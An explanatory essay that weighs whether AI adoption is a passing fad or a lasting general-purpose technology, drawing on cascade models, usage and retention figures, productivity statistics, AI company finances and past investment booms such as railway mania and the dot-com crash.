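Many programmers in METR's first trial kept using Cursor even though it had slowed them down, so the number of people using a tool is weak evidence that it helps them. Adoption figures are more useful for recognising fads, if they show why people started and how many stayed.

### How a sensible crowd makes a bad choice

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch model people deciding one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal, such as their impression from an afternoon of trying a new coding agent. Suppose this signal is right 60% of the time. People also see what everyone before them chose, but not why.

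1. The first person has only their own signal and follows it, so everyone else can work out what it was.
2. If the second person's signal agrees with the first person's choice, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and they toss a coin.
3. Suppose both adopted. The third person knows that the first signal was good and that the second probably was, so they adopt even if their own signal is bad.
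4. The third person would have adopted either way, so their choice tells the fourth person nothing. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after them.

Bayes' rule shows why the third person is right to ignore their own evidence. If the product is good, the chance that the first two people both adopt is 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 0.48. If it's bad, the chance is 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6/2) = 0.28. Two adoptions therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1.71. A bad private signal has a ratio of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of about 1.14, or a 53% chance that the product is good.

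Each pair of people has a 48% chance of starting a cascade towards the right choice and a 28% chance of starting one towards the wrong choice. In the other 24% of cases, one adopts and one rejects, and the next person is in the same position as the first. The crowd ends up wrong 0.28/(0.48 + 0.28) = 37% of the time, which matches the general formula in the paper. A person relying on their own signal would be wrong 40% of the time, so following a cascade is only slightly more reliable, even if a million people have joined it. If 101 people had shared their signals and taken a vote, they would have been wrong about 2% of the time.

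A small piece of news can also break up a huge cascade. Suppose a published test finds the product bad, and the test is no more reliable than one private signal. The odds fall from 1.71 to 1.14, and the next person with a bad signal will reject the product, even if 10,000 people have already adopted it.

People seem to follow others less readily than the cascade model assumes. In 2010 the economist Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 laboratory experiments based on the model and found that people relied too much on their own information when they should have followed others. The model also leaves out what users learn after they adopt a product. A developer can try most AI products in an hour and drop them the next day, so a cascade should affect how many people try a product more than how many keep it.

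### Looking up to date

Firms can also follow a crowd to improve their image. In 1996, the management scholar Eric Abrahamson described management fashions as passing collective beliefs that some technique is at the forefront of good management. Consultants, business schools and the business press spread these beliefs, and managers who ignore them risk looking outdated.

Ping Wang tested this idea on technology in *Chasing the Hottest IT*, a 2010 study of 109 large American companies over more than a decade. Companies that the press associated with a fashionable technology did not perform better, but they had better reputations and paid their executives more. Companies that invested in such a technology also gained in reputation and executive pay, and their performance got worse at first but improved later.

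That later improvement makes it hard to use the study against AI, since a fashionable technology can still help the firms that actually invest in it. Wang's results are also correlations, and companies that invest in new technology differ from others in many ways. But the results suggest that a press release announcing that a bank has "adopted AI" is weak evidence that the bank works any better, because the bank would gain from the announcement either way.

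Individuals have similar motives. In *Please stop the AI Confidence Theater*, Verna (2026), who works at an AI company and uses AI all day, complains that people in technology now boast about how many tokens they use and how many agents they run, instead of about revenue. When people told her that AI had changed their lives, she asked them to show her something they couldn't do their work without. Few could, and most showed her basic tasks such as summarising messages. Her question is a good one, though she only put it to whoever she happened to ask.

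### What each figure counts

Companies usually announce the adoption figure that looks best, and a fad can produce most of them.

| Measure | What it counts | Does a fad produce it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | People who installed the product | Yes |
| Trial accounts | People who signed up, perhaps for an hour | Yes |
| Weekly use | Everyone who used it that week, new or old | Yes, while newcomers keep arriving |
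| Retention | The share of starters still using it after a stated time | Only in the early weeks |
| Paid renewal | Customers who pay again when their first term ends | Sometimes, if a manager renews without checking who uses it |
| Use people would pay not to lose | What someone would give up to keep it | Rarely |

Weekly use is the easiest of these figures to misread. An app that gains a million new users and loses half of its existing users every week will settle at two million weekly users, which looks healthy. If new users then stop arriving, only about 31,000 people will still be using it six weeks later.

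Retention avoids this problem because it tracks one group of new users over time, but the first month's figure doesn't show whether they will stay. Suppose two apps each keep 40% of their new users after a month. One then falls to 20%, 10% and 5% in the following months, while the other falls to 32%, 30% and 29%. The second has found people who want to keep using it.

The last measure is the most convincing but the hardest to collect. Economists have paid people to go without Facebook for a few weeks to find out what it was worth to them. This is better than asking people to imagine going without a product, as OpenAI did with its staff.

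### Jev's month

On 15 September 2026 the start-up TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that doesn't write text. A developer gives it some information and a question with a fixed set of answers, and it returns a probability for each answer. In an example from Understanding AI's *Understanding Jev, the new model everyone is talking about* (2026), Jev might give the comment "tabsfsclkj" a 0.98 probability of being spam. The developer's program can then act on the number, for instance by hiding any comment that scores above 0.8.

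The announcement got almost 40 million views on Twitter. Within a week, more than 100,000 people had joined the company's Discord, and about 2,000 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, used Jev, or about one project for every 20,000 views. TypeSafe AI's *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026) reports that the company raised $870 million in October at a valuation of $7.5 billion. Newcomer's *Startups Work to Impress on X as VCs Look for Buzz* reports that this was 40 times the company's value less than a month earlier, and that the company had no revenue. Newcomer also reports that a rival start-up offered to pay an investor with a large following to promote its own launch video, so views aren't always a sign of interest.

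Vercel, which hosts web applications, has better data because its AI Gateway connects developers' programs to many companies' models. Almost 13% of its paying teams used Jev within 24 hours, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Vercel said in *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* that this was more than twice the share of any other recent launch. After two weeks the figure was 35%, nearly double that of the next most used model, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de IA que no escribe texto* (2026).

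These figures measure trial use. A team that joined on the first day had hardly any time to test Jev, so its choice mostly showed curiosity, and the next team could learn little from it. Jev was also extremely cheap to try. Goldstuck, in *Signpost*, puts the price at $42 per billion input tokens. A million decisions of 1,000 tokens would cost $42, against $4,000 for the input alone with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. TypeSafe claims that a third of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, are "getting their Jev on", but that could include companies where only one engineer has signed up.

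The company exaggerated some of Jev's strengths too. It said in its launch post that Jev can't hallucinate, but this only means that Jev always gives one of the permitted answers, which may be wrong. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* notes that Jev can misclassify information and that irrelevant material makes it less accurate. TypeSafe also calculated that Jev was up to 194 times faster than frontier models. When Vercel replaced an OpenAI model with Jev to check whether its agents' commands were safe, a Vercel engineer found Jev more accurate and 5 to 18 times faster. That is a big improvement, but at most about a tenth of the speed-up TypeSafe claimed. The two comparisons used different models, though, and Vercel sells access to Jev.

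By 19 October, Ewerlöf (2026), in *The rise and fall of Jev hype*, thought the excitement had died away almost as fast as it had grown. He thinks this happened because people found that Jev was often wrong and that free rivals did some jobs better for the money. He gives no usage figures and says Jev "isn't dead". This supports provisionally calling the attention a fad, but it doesn't show that developers stopped using the model. TechRadar's list of the most used paid models on Vercel in October leaves Jev out, which could mean that its use had fallen or that Vercel ranks such models separately.

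The idea has caught on. OpenAI announced its own version on 29 September, and Amazon's cloud business and Cloudflare followed on 1 October. Cloudflare reported that, in its own test, its smaller model made decisions in 39 milliseconds, compared with 524 for Jev. Smith (2026) reports in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* that Microsoft had a rival model by 13 October. In November, models of this type handled almost a third of requests on Vercel's gateway, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*.

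A third of requests is probably a much smaller share of the money or the work, because one program can make thousands of tiny decisions an hour. It is still evidence that people haven't lost interest, since programs make these requests automatically and a developer who had tired of the idea would have removed them.

### Leaving one model for the next

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 accounted for 13.2% of spending on Vercel's gateway in July 2026 and 4.9% in August, when nine in ten of the teams that had used it had cut back. This was almost as steep as the fall in downloads of the Sora app, and it took one month instead of three. But TechCentral.ie reports that more of the teams that cut back moved to Claude Opus 5 than to any other model. They could do the same work with Opus 5 at about half the price per token, and its share of spending grew to 22.5%.

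Switching models quickly is now normal. Clubic reports that within a month of a model's peak, three in four teams using it had moved to another. Of those that switched, four in five chose a newer model and six in ten chose a different company's. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) puts the typical model's "half-life" at about six weeks. A steady half-life of six weeks would leave 63% of a model's users after four weeks, not 25%, so the two figures must measure different things. Vercel's customers also switch more easily than most, since easy switching is the main reason to use its gateway. But *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) also found frequent turnover among the leading models in data from Microsoft's cloud service and another gateway.

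Total use grew throughout. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume*, both use and spending rose in July, although 81% of that month's tokens ran on models that weren't on the gateway six months earlier.

This makes retention figures for single models look worse than they are. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, estimates in *the ai colander* that AI models keep between high single digits and about 40% of their customers after five months, compared with roughly 90% for business software. That should seriously concern anyone investing in one model, but software companies don't count customers as lost when they move to a newer version of the same program. A better test of whether AI itself is a fad would be how many of the customers who left a model were still paying for any model.

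### A dip in the Census figures

AI use at work also appeared to fall in the autumn of 2025. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In November, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* called demand for AI "surprisingly flimsy". It estimated that the share of workers at firms using AI had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp fall at the largest firms.

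In *Five signs that Generative AI is losing traction*, Marcus had already pointed to Census data that autumn, slower growth in downloads of ChatGPT's app, and falling use of tools that write programs from a plain description. He also said he would bet a lot of money that Sora's app would rise and fall, which it did. A year later, his broader claim that generative AI was losing traction looks wrong. In December 2026, Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported Census figures showing that about a quarter of businesses were using AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms.

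The increase from 11% to 25% overstates the change, because the figures aren't comparable. Mint's estimate is weighted by employment, and the Bureau has since broadened its question. In 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods and services", which could exclude a factory whose accountants used AI every day. The newer question covers any part of the business. The narrow wording also undermines the pessimistic reading, since a one-point fall on that question was weak evidence that people were giving up AI.

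### Who stays

Gallup's employee survey *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, published in November 2026, found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 45% a year earlier, and 16% used it every day, up from 10%. Daily use therefore grew by about 60% and overall use by about 18%. If people were mostly trying AI because everyone else was, occasional use should have grown fastest.

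Some of those people may use AI because their managers want them to, and Verna says companies reward showing off about AI at every level. Gallup's figures are also self-reported, though people are probably better at remembering whether they used a tool today than at judging how much time it saved. More importantly, most employees still don't use AI every day, and almost half rarely or never use it, so the figures are good evidence of a lasting habit only among a minority.

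The best published evidence on whether people keep using general assistants comes from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by OpenAI staff and outside economists. It grouped users by when they signed up and tracked how many messages each group sent. The earliest group sent slightly fewer messages over 2023 and 2024, then more from late 2024, and by mid-2025 was sending more than ever. This doesn't show how many people stayed, because a few heavy users could have made up for many who left. But the group's use peaked long after the novelty had worn off, which is hard to explain if ChatGPT was a fad.

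Enthusiasm normally drives a fad, but programmers' use of AI tools has grown while their enthusiasm has fallen. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% the year before, while the share with a favourable view of the tools fell from more than 70% to 60%. Some of these developers may have had no choice, but some programmers turned down paid work in METR's second trial because they would have had to do it without AI.

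Renewal figures would be the strongest evidence of whether businesses think AI is worth its price, but AI companies seldom publish them. They do publish revenue, which combines spending by old and new customers.

### The Gartner hype cycle

Ewerlöf says Jev went from the "Peak of Inflated Expectations" to the "Trough of Disillusionment" in record time. The terms come from the hype cycle, a curve that the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995 and that many people use to explain excitement about technology. After some trigger, expectations rise to the peak and then crash into the trough. They climb again more slowly along the "Slope of Enlightenment" as people learn what the technology is good for, then level off at the "Plateau of Productivity".

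Few technologies seem to follow the hype cycle. In 2024 The Economist traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth went from excitement to disappointment to widespread use. It also estimated that six in ten of those that fell into the trough of disappointment never came out. If both figures cover the same technologies, about half fell into the trough, and the rest either spread without a crash or never attracted much excitement.

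The investor Michael Mullany reached a similar conclusion in 2016 after going through Gartner's yearly charts since 2000. Of the more than 200 technologies that had appeared on them, only a handful had moved along the curve even roughly as Gartner's picture suggests. Dozens appeared in only one year. Once a technology is dropped, later charts don't show it remaining at the bottom, so it doesn't count against the curve.

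The curve therefore doesn't show whether a technology in the trough will recover. Its vertical axis shows expectations, which have no unit, and a technology that will reach the plateau looks the same there as one that won't. Based on The Economist's estimate, the chance of recovery would be about 40%, and the curve gives no reason to raise or lower that figure for a particular technology.

Gartner's Hype Cycle measures opinion, which can move differently from use. Gartner placed generative AI at the peak in 2023 and said it was entering the trough in 2025. Over the next year, the share of American employees using AI every day rose from 10% to 16%. Gartner may well have been right that executives were disappointed, but an investor who took "trough" to mean that people were giving up on AI would have been wrong.

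What people did after they left is much more informative. Most of Sora's former users no longer needed the app for anything, while the teams that dropped Claude Fable 5 moved the same work to another model. Vercel could settle this for Jev by publishing how many of the 35% of teams that tried it in September were still using it in December, and how many of the rest had switched to a rival.

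## Productivity, profits and investment booms

Retention figures can show that people have formed a habit, but not that a technology is transformative. A lasting change in how the economy works should eventually raise productivity, the value of what people produce per hour of work.

### Three marks of a general-purpose technology

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, write that AI appears to have all three marks of a general-purpose technology. They point to fast-growing adoption, steadily improving models and a rush of related products such as coding assistants.

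Some of this is easy to follow in published figures, such as the share of businesses using AI or the length of task that models can finish. Further inventions are harder to count. One early sign comes from McKinsey's annual survey of companies, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with coding agents.

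A technology can have these marks for years before it has much effect, and the effect can fade. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), compare AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity as it spread, but the gains stopped once everyone had one. The dynamo led to decades of further inventions, and the microscope made research itself more productive. They think generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope.

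If AI raises output per hour by 10% over ten years, it adds about one percentage point a year to growth in that decade, whichever invention it resembles. The faster growth would then end if AI is like the light bulb, or continue if it is like the dynamo.

### Why the effect comes late

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories adopted electric motors. Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power. They took about two more decades to reach half.

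A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts that ran the length of the building. Belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners often built several storeys to keep the machines close to the engine. The shafts had to turn even when only a few machines were working. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor but kept the shafts, so they gained little.

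The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then put the whole factory on one floor, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. The new layout often required a new building, and owners were reluctant to scrap an old one that still made money. Productivity in American manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s, and David estimated that the spread of electric motors accounted for about half of the acceleration.

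A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps the same forms, approvals and meetings is like a factory that replaced its engine and kept the shafts. Software doesn't need a new building, however, so AI could spread much faster than electric motors did. And David's case is famous because the gains did arrive, so it can't show how often a slow start leads to a large effect.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain another reason for the delay in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology spend a lot of time redesigning work, training people and organising data. National statistics mostly don't count this investment as output.

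Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. For one year, ten of them stop their usual work to redesign the firm's processes around AI. Output falls from $10 million to $9 million with the same hours, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The next year all 100 go back to their usual work and each produces $115,000. Measured productivity rises by 28%, although it is only 15% higher than before the redesign. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs in the shape of a J.

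Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson adjusted American figures for this kind of hidden investment in computers and software. They found that total factor productivity, which accounts for the equipment people use as well as their work, was 15.9% higher in 2017 than the official level. The effect can therefore be large, but a dip alone doesn't show whether gains will follow, because a firm that wastes a year on a useless redesign also has one.

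### A fast tool in a slow job

Even a very good tool can have a small effect if it helps with only part of a job. Suppose an accountant works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them, or 30%, drafting reports. An agent makes the drafting ten times faster, so it takes 1.2 hours. The other 28 hours of work stay the same. The week's work now takes 29.2 hours, so the accountant is only about 1.4 times as fast. The general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is:

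overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the job that the tool speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes.

| Share of the job | Speed-up of that share | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 30% | 10 times | 1.4 times |
| 30% | 1,000 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 10 times | 2.2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |

Once the drafting is ten times faster, making it even faster adds little to the overall speed-up. If the accountant also needs four hours a week to check the agent's drafts, the overall speed-up falls to 1.2 times.

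The effect on the whole economy is even smaller. If jobs like this one make up 10% of all working hours, a 1.4-fold speed-up saves about 2.7% of all hours. Spread over ten years, that adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and only if people use the time they save for equally valuable work. In a Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) offer bottlenecks like these as one reason large gains in experiments haven't added up to a visible gain for the whole economy.

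Some industries may be bottlenecks too. The Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen’s Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed* reports a talk in which Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, argued that regulation will slow AI's effect on health care, education and housing. A prediction of a modest economic effect is more credible coming from an AI investor, but his argument also supports lighter regulation, which is in his interest.

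In the table, doubling the share of the job from 30% to 60% raises the speed-up from 1.4 to 2.2, and raising the share to 90% takes the speed-up above 5. If agents gradually take over more of a job, the early gains will look disappointing and the later ones will come much faster, which is a reason for sceptics to be cautious about judging agents by their early gains.

### Productivity in 2026

American productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That is how much it would grow in a year at the quarter's pace, so output per hour rose by about 0.9% in those three months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the increase over the whole year, which is more informative.

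Quarterly productivity figures are very noisy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 4.9%, but growth over that year was only 1.9%. In August 2026 the Bureau estimated second-quarter growth at 1.4%, and in November it raised the figure to 2.1%. Quoting the 4.9% or the 1.4% alone could have misled readers about whether the AI boom had arrived.

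Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. If that difference lasted ten years, an hour's work would produce about 7% more than it would have at the earlier rate. But the period since 2019 includes almost three years before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and productivity grew by 2.1% in the latest year, slightly below the average since 2019. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI, and that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far.

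These figures rule out the claim that AI has added several points a year to American productivity growth. Even one point is unlikely, because the rest of the economy would have grown by only 1.1% last year, well below its pace before 2019. The figures can't rule out a gain of a few tenths of a point, which is smaller than the later revision to the August estimate.

Industry figures should show an effect earlier. Soto and colleagues grouped industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, but the trends in all the groups have been fairly steady, so the difference may have little to do with AI. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, found that AI raises productivity in its main model, but the result was less robust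 under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

Some of the gain from AI may be missing from the statistics. The Adam Smith Institute's *We don’t believe the productivity numbers about AI* quotes Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, who calls the payoff "a forecast rather than an observation". It replies that productivity figures measure output at market prices, so they leave out the value of free services such as WhatsApp calls. This is true, and it applies to the free version of ChatGPT too. But it can't explain why businesses that sell their output haven't shown a clear gain, and nobody can test whether the statistics miss AI's benefits in the same way without a separate measure of those benefits.

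### Jobs

The evidence on jobs is mixed, according to *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review from Brookings, a Washington think tank. A study of payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment fell more for young workers in occupations highly exposed to AI, but not in less exposed ones. Using a government survey, Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen less among workers in the more exposed occupations.

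Both results could be right. Companies can hire fewer young people without making older workers unemployed, and the payroll records, unlike the survey, include enough people to study narrow age groups. But Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and think rising interest rates are a better explanation than AI. The Bureau of Economic Analysis paper even links AI to a shift towards younger, relatively less educated workers.

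The Tribune reports that American employers had about 7.5 million vacancies in September 2026, and that layoffs were little changed at 1.6 million. AI therefore hasn't caused mass unemployment in the United States. It could still be making first jobs harder for some graduates to find, which layoff figures wouldn't show because they don't count people who were never hired.

Company statements are weak evidence of AI's effect on productivity and jobs. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) notes that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, even though the effect isn't clear in national data. Brookings points out that a chief executive would rather blame layoffs on AI than admit hiring too many people after the pandemic. More companies also predict job cuts than go on to make them. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce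 their organisation's workforce within a year. The share reporting a reduction in 2026 was about half that, yet 39% now expect one in the coming year.

### Profits

McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Only 37% said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's profits before interest and taxes, about the same as a year earlier. About 6% were "high performers", who attributed at least 5% of those profits to AI and called its effect significant. That share hadn't changed either. Over the same year, the share of organisations using AI across the business rose from 38% to 44%.

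Meanwhile, 80% of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive. The bottleneck calculation could explain the difference, but so could people misjudging their own speed. The programmers in METR's first trial also thought they had become faster.

The 37% figure is a rough measure. It counts respondents who reported any effect, so it would not change if a company's gain from AI grew from 1% to 4% of profits. Most of the people who answered questions about their own work were executives or senior managers, and few of them can measure how much of their company's profit came from AI. McKinsey also sells advice on getting more out of AI, so it benefits from a finding that most companies use it badly.

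A bigger problem is that a useful technology may not raise its users' profits. If only one law firm uses AI to write contracts at half the cost, its profits rise. But if every firm does, they will compete for clients by cutting prices, and the clients will get most of the benefit. The survey is therefore good evidence that AI hadn't produced large profits for most companies by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about its value to the economy.

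The clearest profits from the AI boom have gone to its suppliers. Some estimates attribute a third of third-quarter profit growth at America's 500 largest listed companies to two chip makers, Nvidia and Micron, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing in the Chaos*. Their profits show how much other companies are spending on AI, but not whether that spending will pay off.

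### Telling a late effect from no effect

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, then slowed again about ten years later. Mukherjee applies Solow's remark to AI in *The AI productivity boom has begun*. But the remark was equally true of many technologies that never raised productivity.

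Weak statistics in 2026 therefore barely help to distinguish a late effect from no effect. If a reader thinks both are equally likely, and that today's figures had a 90% chance of appearing if a large effect is coming and a 95% chance if it isn't, the reader's confidence in a large effect should fall only from 50% to about 49%. The figures are strong evidence against predictions that AI would have transformed the economy by now.

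Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening productivity gap between exposed industries and others, a sustained change in exposed jobs, and a link between investment and productivity. Other observations would help too:

| What to watch | If a large effect is on its way | If the effect is small |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity in exposed industries | It pulls further ahead for several years | The gap stays about as wide as before ChatGPT |
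| Companies that redesigned their work early | They pull ahead of similar companies that only bought the tools | They do about as well as the others |
| Hiring of young people in exposed jobs | It stays low, or the jobs change, even after interest rates fall | It recovers when borrowing gets cheaper |
| Prices in competitive industries that use AI heavily | They fall relative to other prices | They follow other prices |
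| Customers when AI suppliers charge the full cost | Most keep paying | Many leave |

Each of these comparisons needs a deadline. Suppose a reader is 50% confident that a large effect is coming, and thinks the gap between industries has a 60% chance of clearly widening by 2032 if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. If the gap hasn't clearly widened by then, the reader's confidence should fall to about 31%. People who keep saying that the effect is coming soon should be able to say which of these observations would change their minds.

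### What AI companies earn and owe

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Customers' willingness to pay that much is hard to reconcile with the idea that hardly anyone finds frontier models useful. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, but growing 47% every quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

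The same results can support different headlines. Anthropic's net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. Such charges usually arise when the shares rise in value. The operating loss, which covers the ordinary business, was $567 million, or about three cents for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic blamed it mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

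The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent roughly two dollars for every dollar it took in. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

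OpenAI's revenue is hard to compare with Anthropic's because the two companies usually count sales through partners differently. In September many outlets reported that OpenAI's annual revenue rate was $70 billion. Axios later explained that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, which added $20 billion. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company that keeps $30, this method records $100 of revenue and the other records $70.

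Both companies need to keep growing fast. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The five largest cloud companies were on course to invest more than $650 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026). That figure includes spending unrelated to AI, but it could also leave out some AI spending because, as Soto and colleagues note, cloud companies increasingly lease data centres.

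Investment in data centres raises economic growth even before anyone uses them, because national accounts count construction and equipment as output. This growth is evidence that companies are building for AI, not that AI is making workers more productive. It ends when the building stops, and in the United States, imports of computer equipment offset much of it in some quarters.

### Money that goes round in a circle

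The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says that AI investment has supported global growth, but calls the financing of that investment "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than double last year's total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that their total financial exposure exceeds $4 trillion.

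Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and the developer reports raising $10 billion. Both announcements are true, but no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer later fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

Suppliers often help customers to pay, as car makers do when they offer loans, and this works well if the customers eventually earn the money. In the late 1990s telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to their customers and suffered when many of those customers went bankrupt. Nvidia's guarantees of other companies' deals have raised similar fears. To judge how much demand is real, a reader would need to know how much of a company's revenue comes from customers spending money that didn't come from the company or its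 investors, but companies seldom publish that figure.

The Bank's warning is about how trouble could spread between lenders and companies, not whether the models work. In the same report, the Bank says that frontier AI became more capable during the period covered.

### Booms that left something behind

The Centre for Future Generations argues that the AI boom differs from the dot-com boom because the leading companies already have substantial revenue. But in earlier booms, investors who paid too much lost money even when the companies had revenue.

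In Britain in the 1840s, railway shares roughly doubled in price in about two and a half years, and Parliament approved thousands of miles of new lines. Prices peaked in 1845 and fell by about two-thirds over the next five years. Many families lost their savings, and investors abandoned a large share of the approved lines before they were built. Yet by 1850 Britain had about 6,000 miles of railway, roughly three times as many as when the boom began. Passenger numbers more than quadrupled over the next twenty years.

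The dot-com boom ended in March 2000. The Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, fell by 78% in two and a half years and took fifteen years to return to its peak. Cisco, which made internet equipment, was earning billions of dollars in profit, but its shares still fell by more than 80% and didn't pass their 2000 peak until December 2025. Meanwhile, the share of American adults using the internet rose from about half in 2000 to about three-quarters in 2010. Telecoms companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and many went bankrupt, but later owners bought the cable cheaply and used it.

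The market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s. These programs applied rules that programmers wrote after interviewing specialists. One of them, XCON, checked orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. Companies rushed to buy expert systems, along with expensive computers designed to run the programming language Lisp. But the rules were costly to maintain, and the programs failed on cases that nobody had foreseen. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, as ordinary workstations became good enough to replace them. Symbolics, a leading maker of Lisp machines, later went bankrupt.

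| Boom | What investors lost | What remained in use |
|---|---|---|
| Railway mania, 1840s | About two-thirds of the value of railway shares | Thousands of miles of track, with fast-growing traffic |
| Dot-com boom, to 2000 | 78% of the value of the Nasdaq | The internet, fibre-optic cable and a few very large companies |
| Expert systems, 1980s | Most of the money in Lisp machines and many specialist firms | Rule-based checks in software for tax, credit and medicine |

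Critics of expert systems were largely right about the technology that companies were selling, which never came close to the general expert its promoters had promised. Critics of railway shares were right about the shares, but anyone who concluded that railways would fade was wrong. The crashes looked similar at the time, so an observer couldn't have judged from a crash alone whether the technology would last.

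A crash in AI shares might also leave less behind than the railway crash did. Track and cable last for decades, but data centre chips become outdated within a few years. Soto and colleagues note that the buildings aren't the main source of a data centre's value, so much of the money is going into the equipment that ages fastest. The power connections and the knowledge of how to train models would last longer, and people would keep the open-weight models they had already downloaded.

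### Carlota Perez's theory of technological revolutions

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez offers a general explanation of why bubbles and lasting technologies coincide. She describes five revolutions since 1771, from mechanised cotton mills to computers. In the first two or three decades of each one, which she calls installation, investors pour money into the new industries, build too much and eventually cause a crash. In the decades after the crash, which she calls deployment, governments and companies adapt their institutions, and the benefits spread across society.

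On this account, the bubble is useful because cautious investors would never have paid for so much track or cable. The account also explains how the people who fund a technology can lose money on it while later users benefit.

Critics object that five cases are too few to establish a pattern, especially when the theorist also chooses their dates. Nathan Rosenberg and Claudio Frischtak had already argued in 1984 that theories of long economic waves needed to show what causes the waves and why they should recur at regular intervals. In Perez's account of the latest revolution, the crash of 2000 should have led into deployment. After the crash of 2008, Perez came to treat the two crashes as parts of one long turning point.

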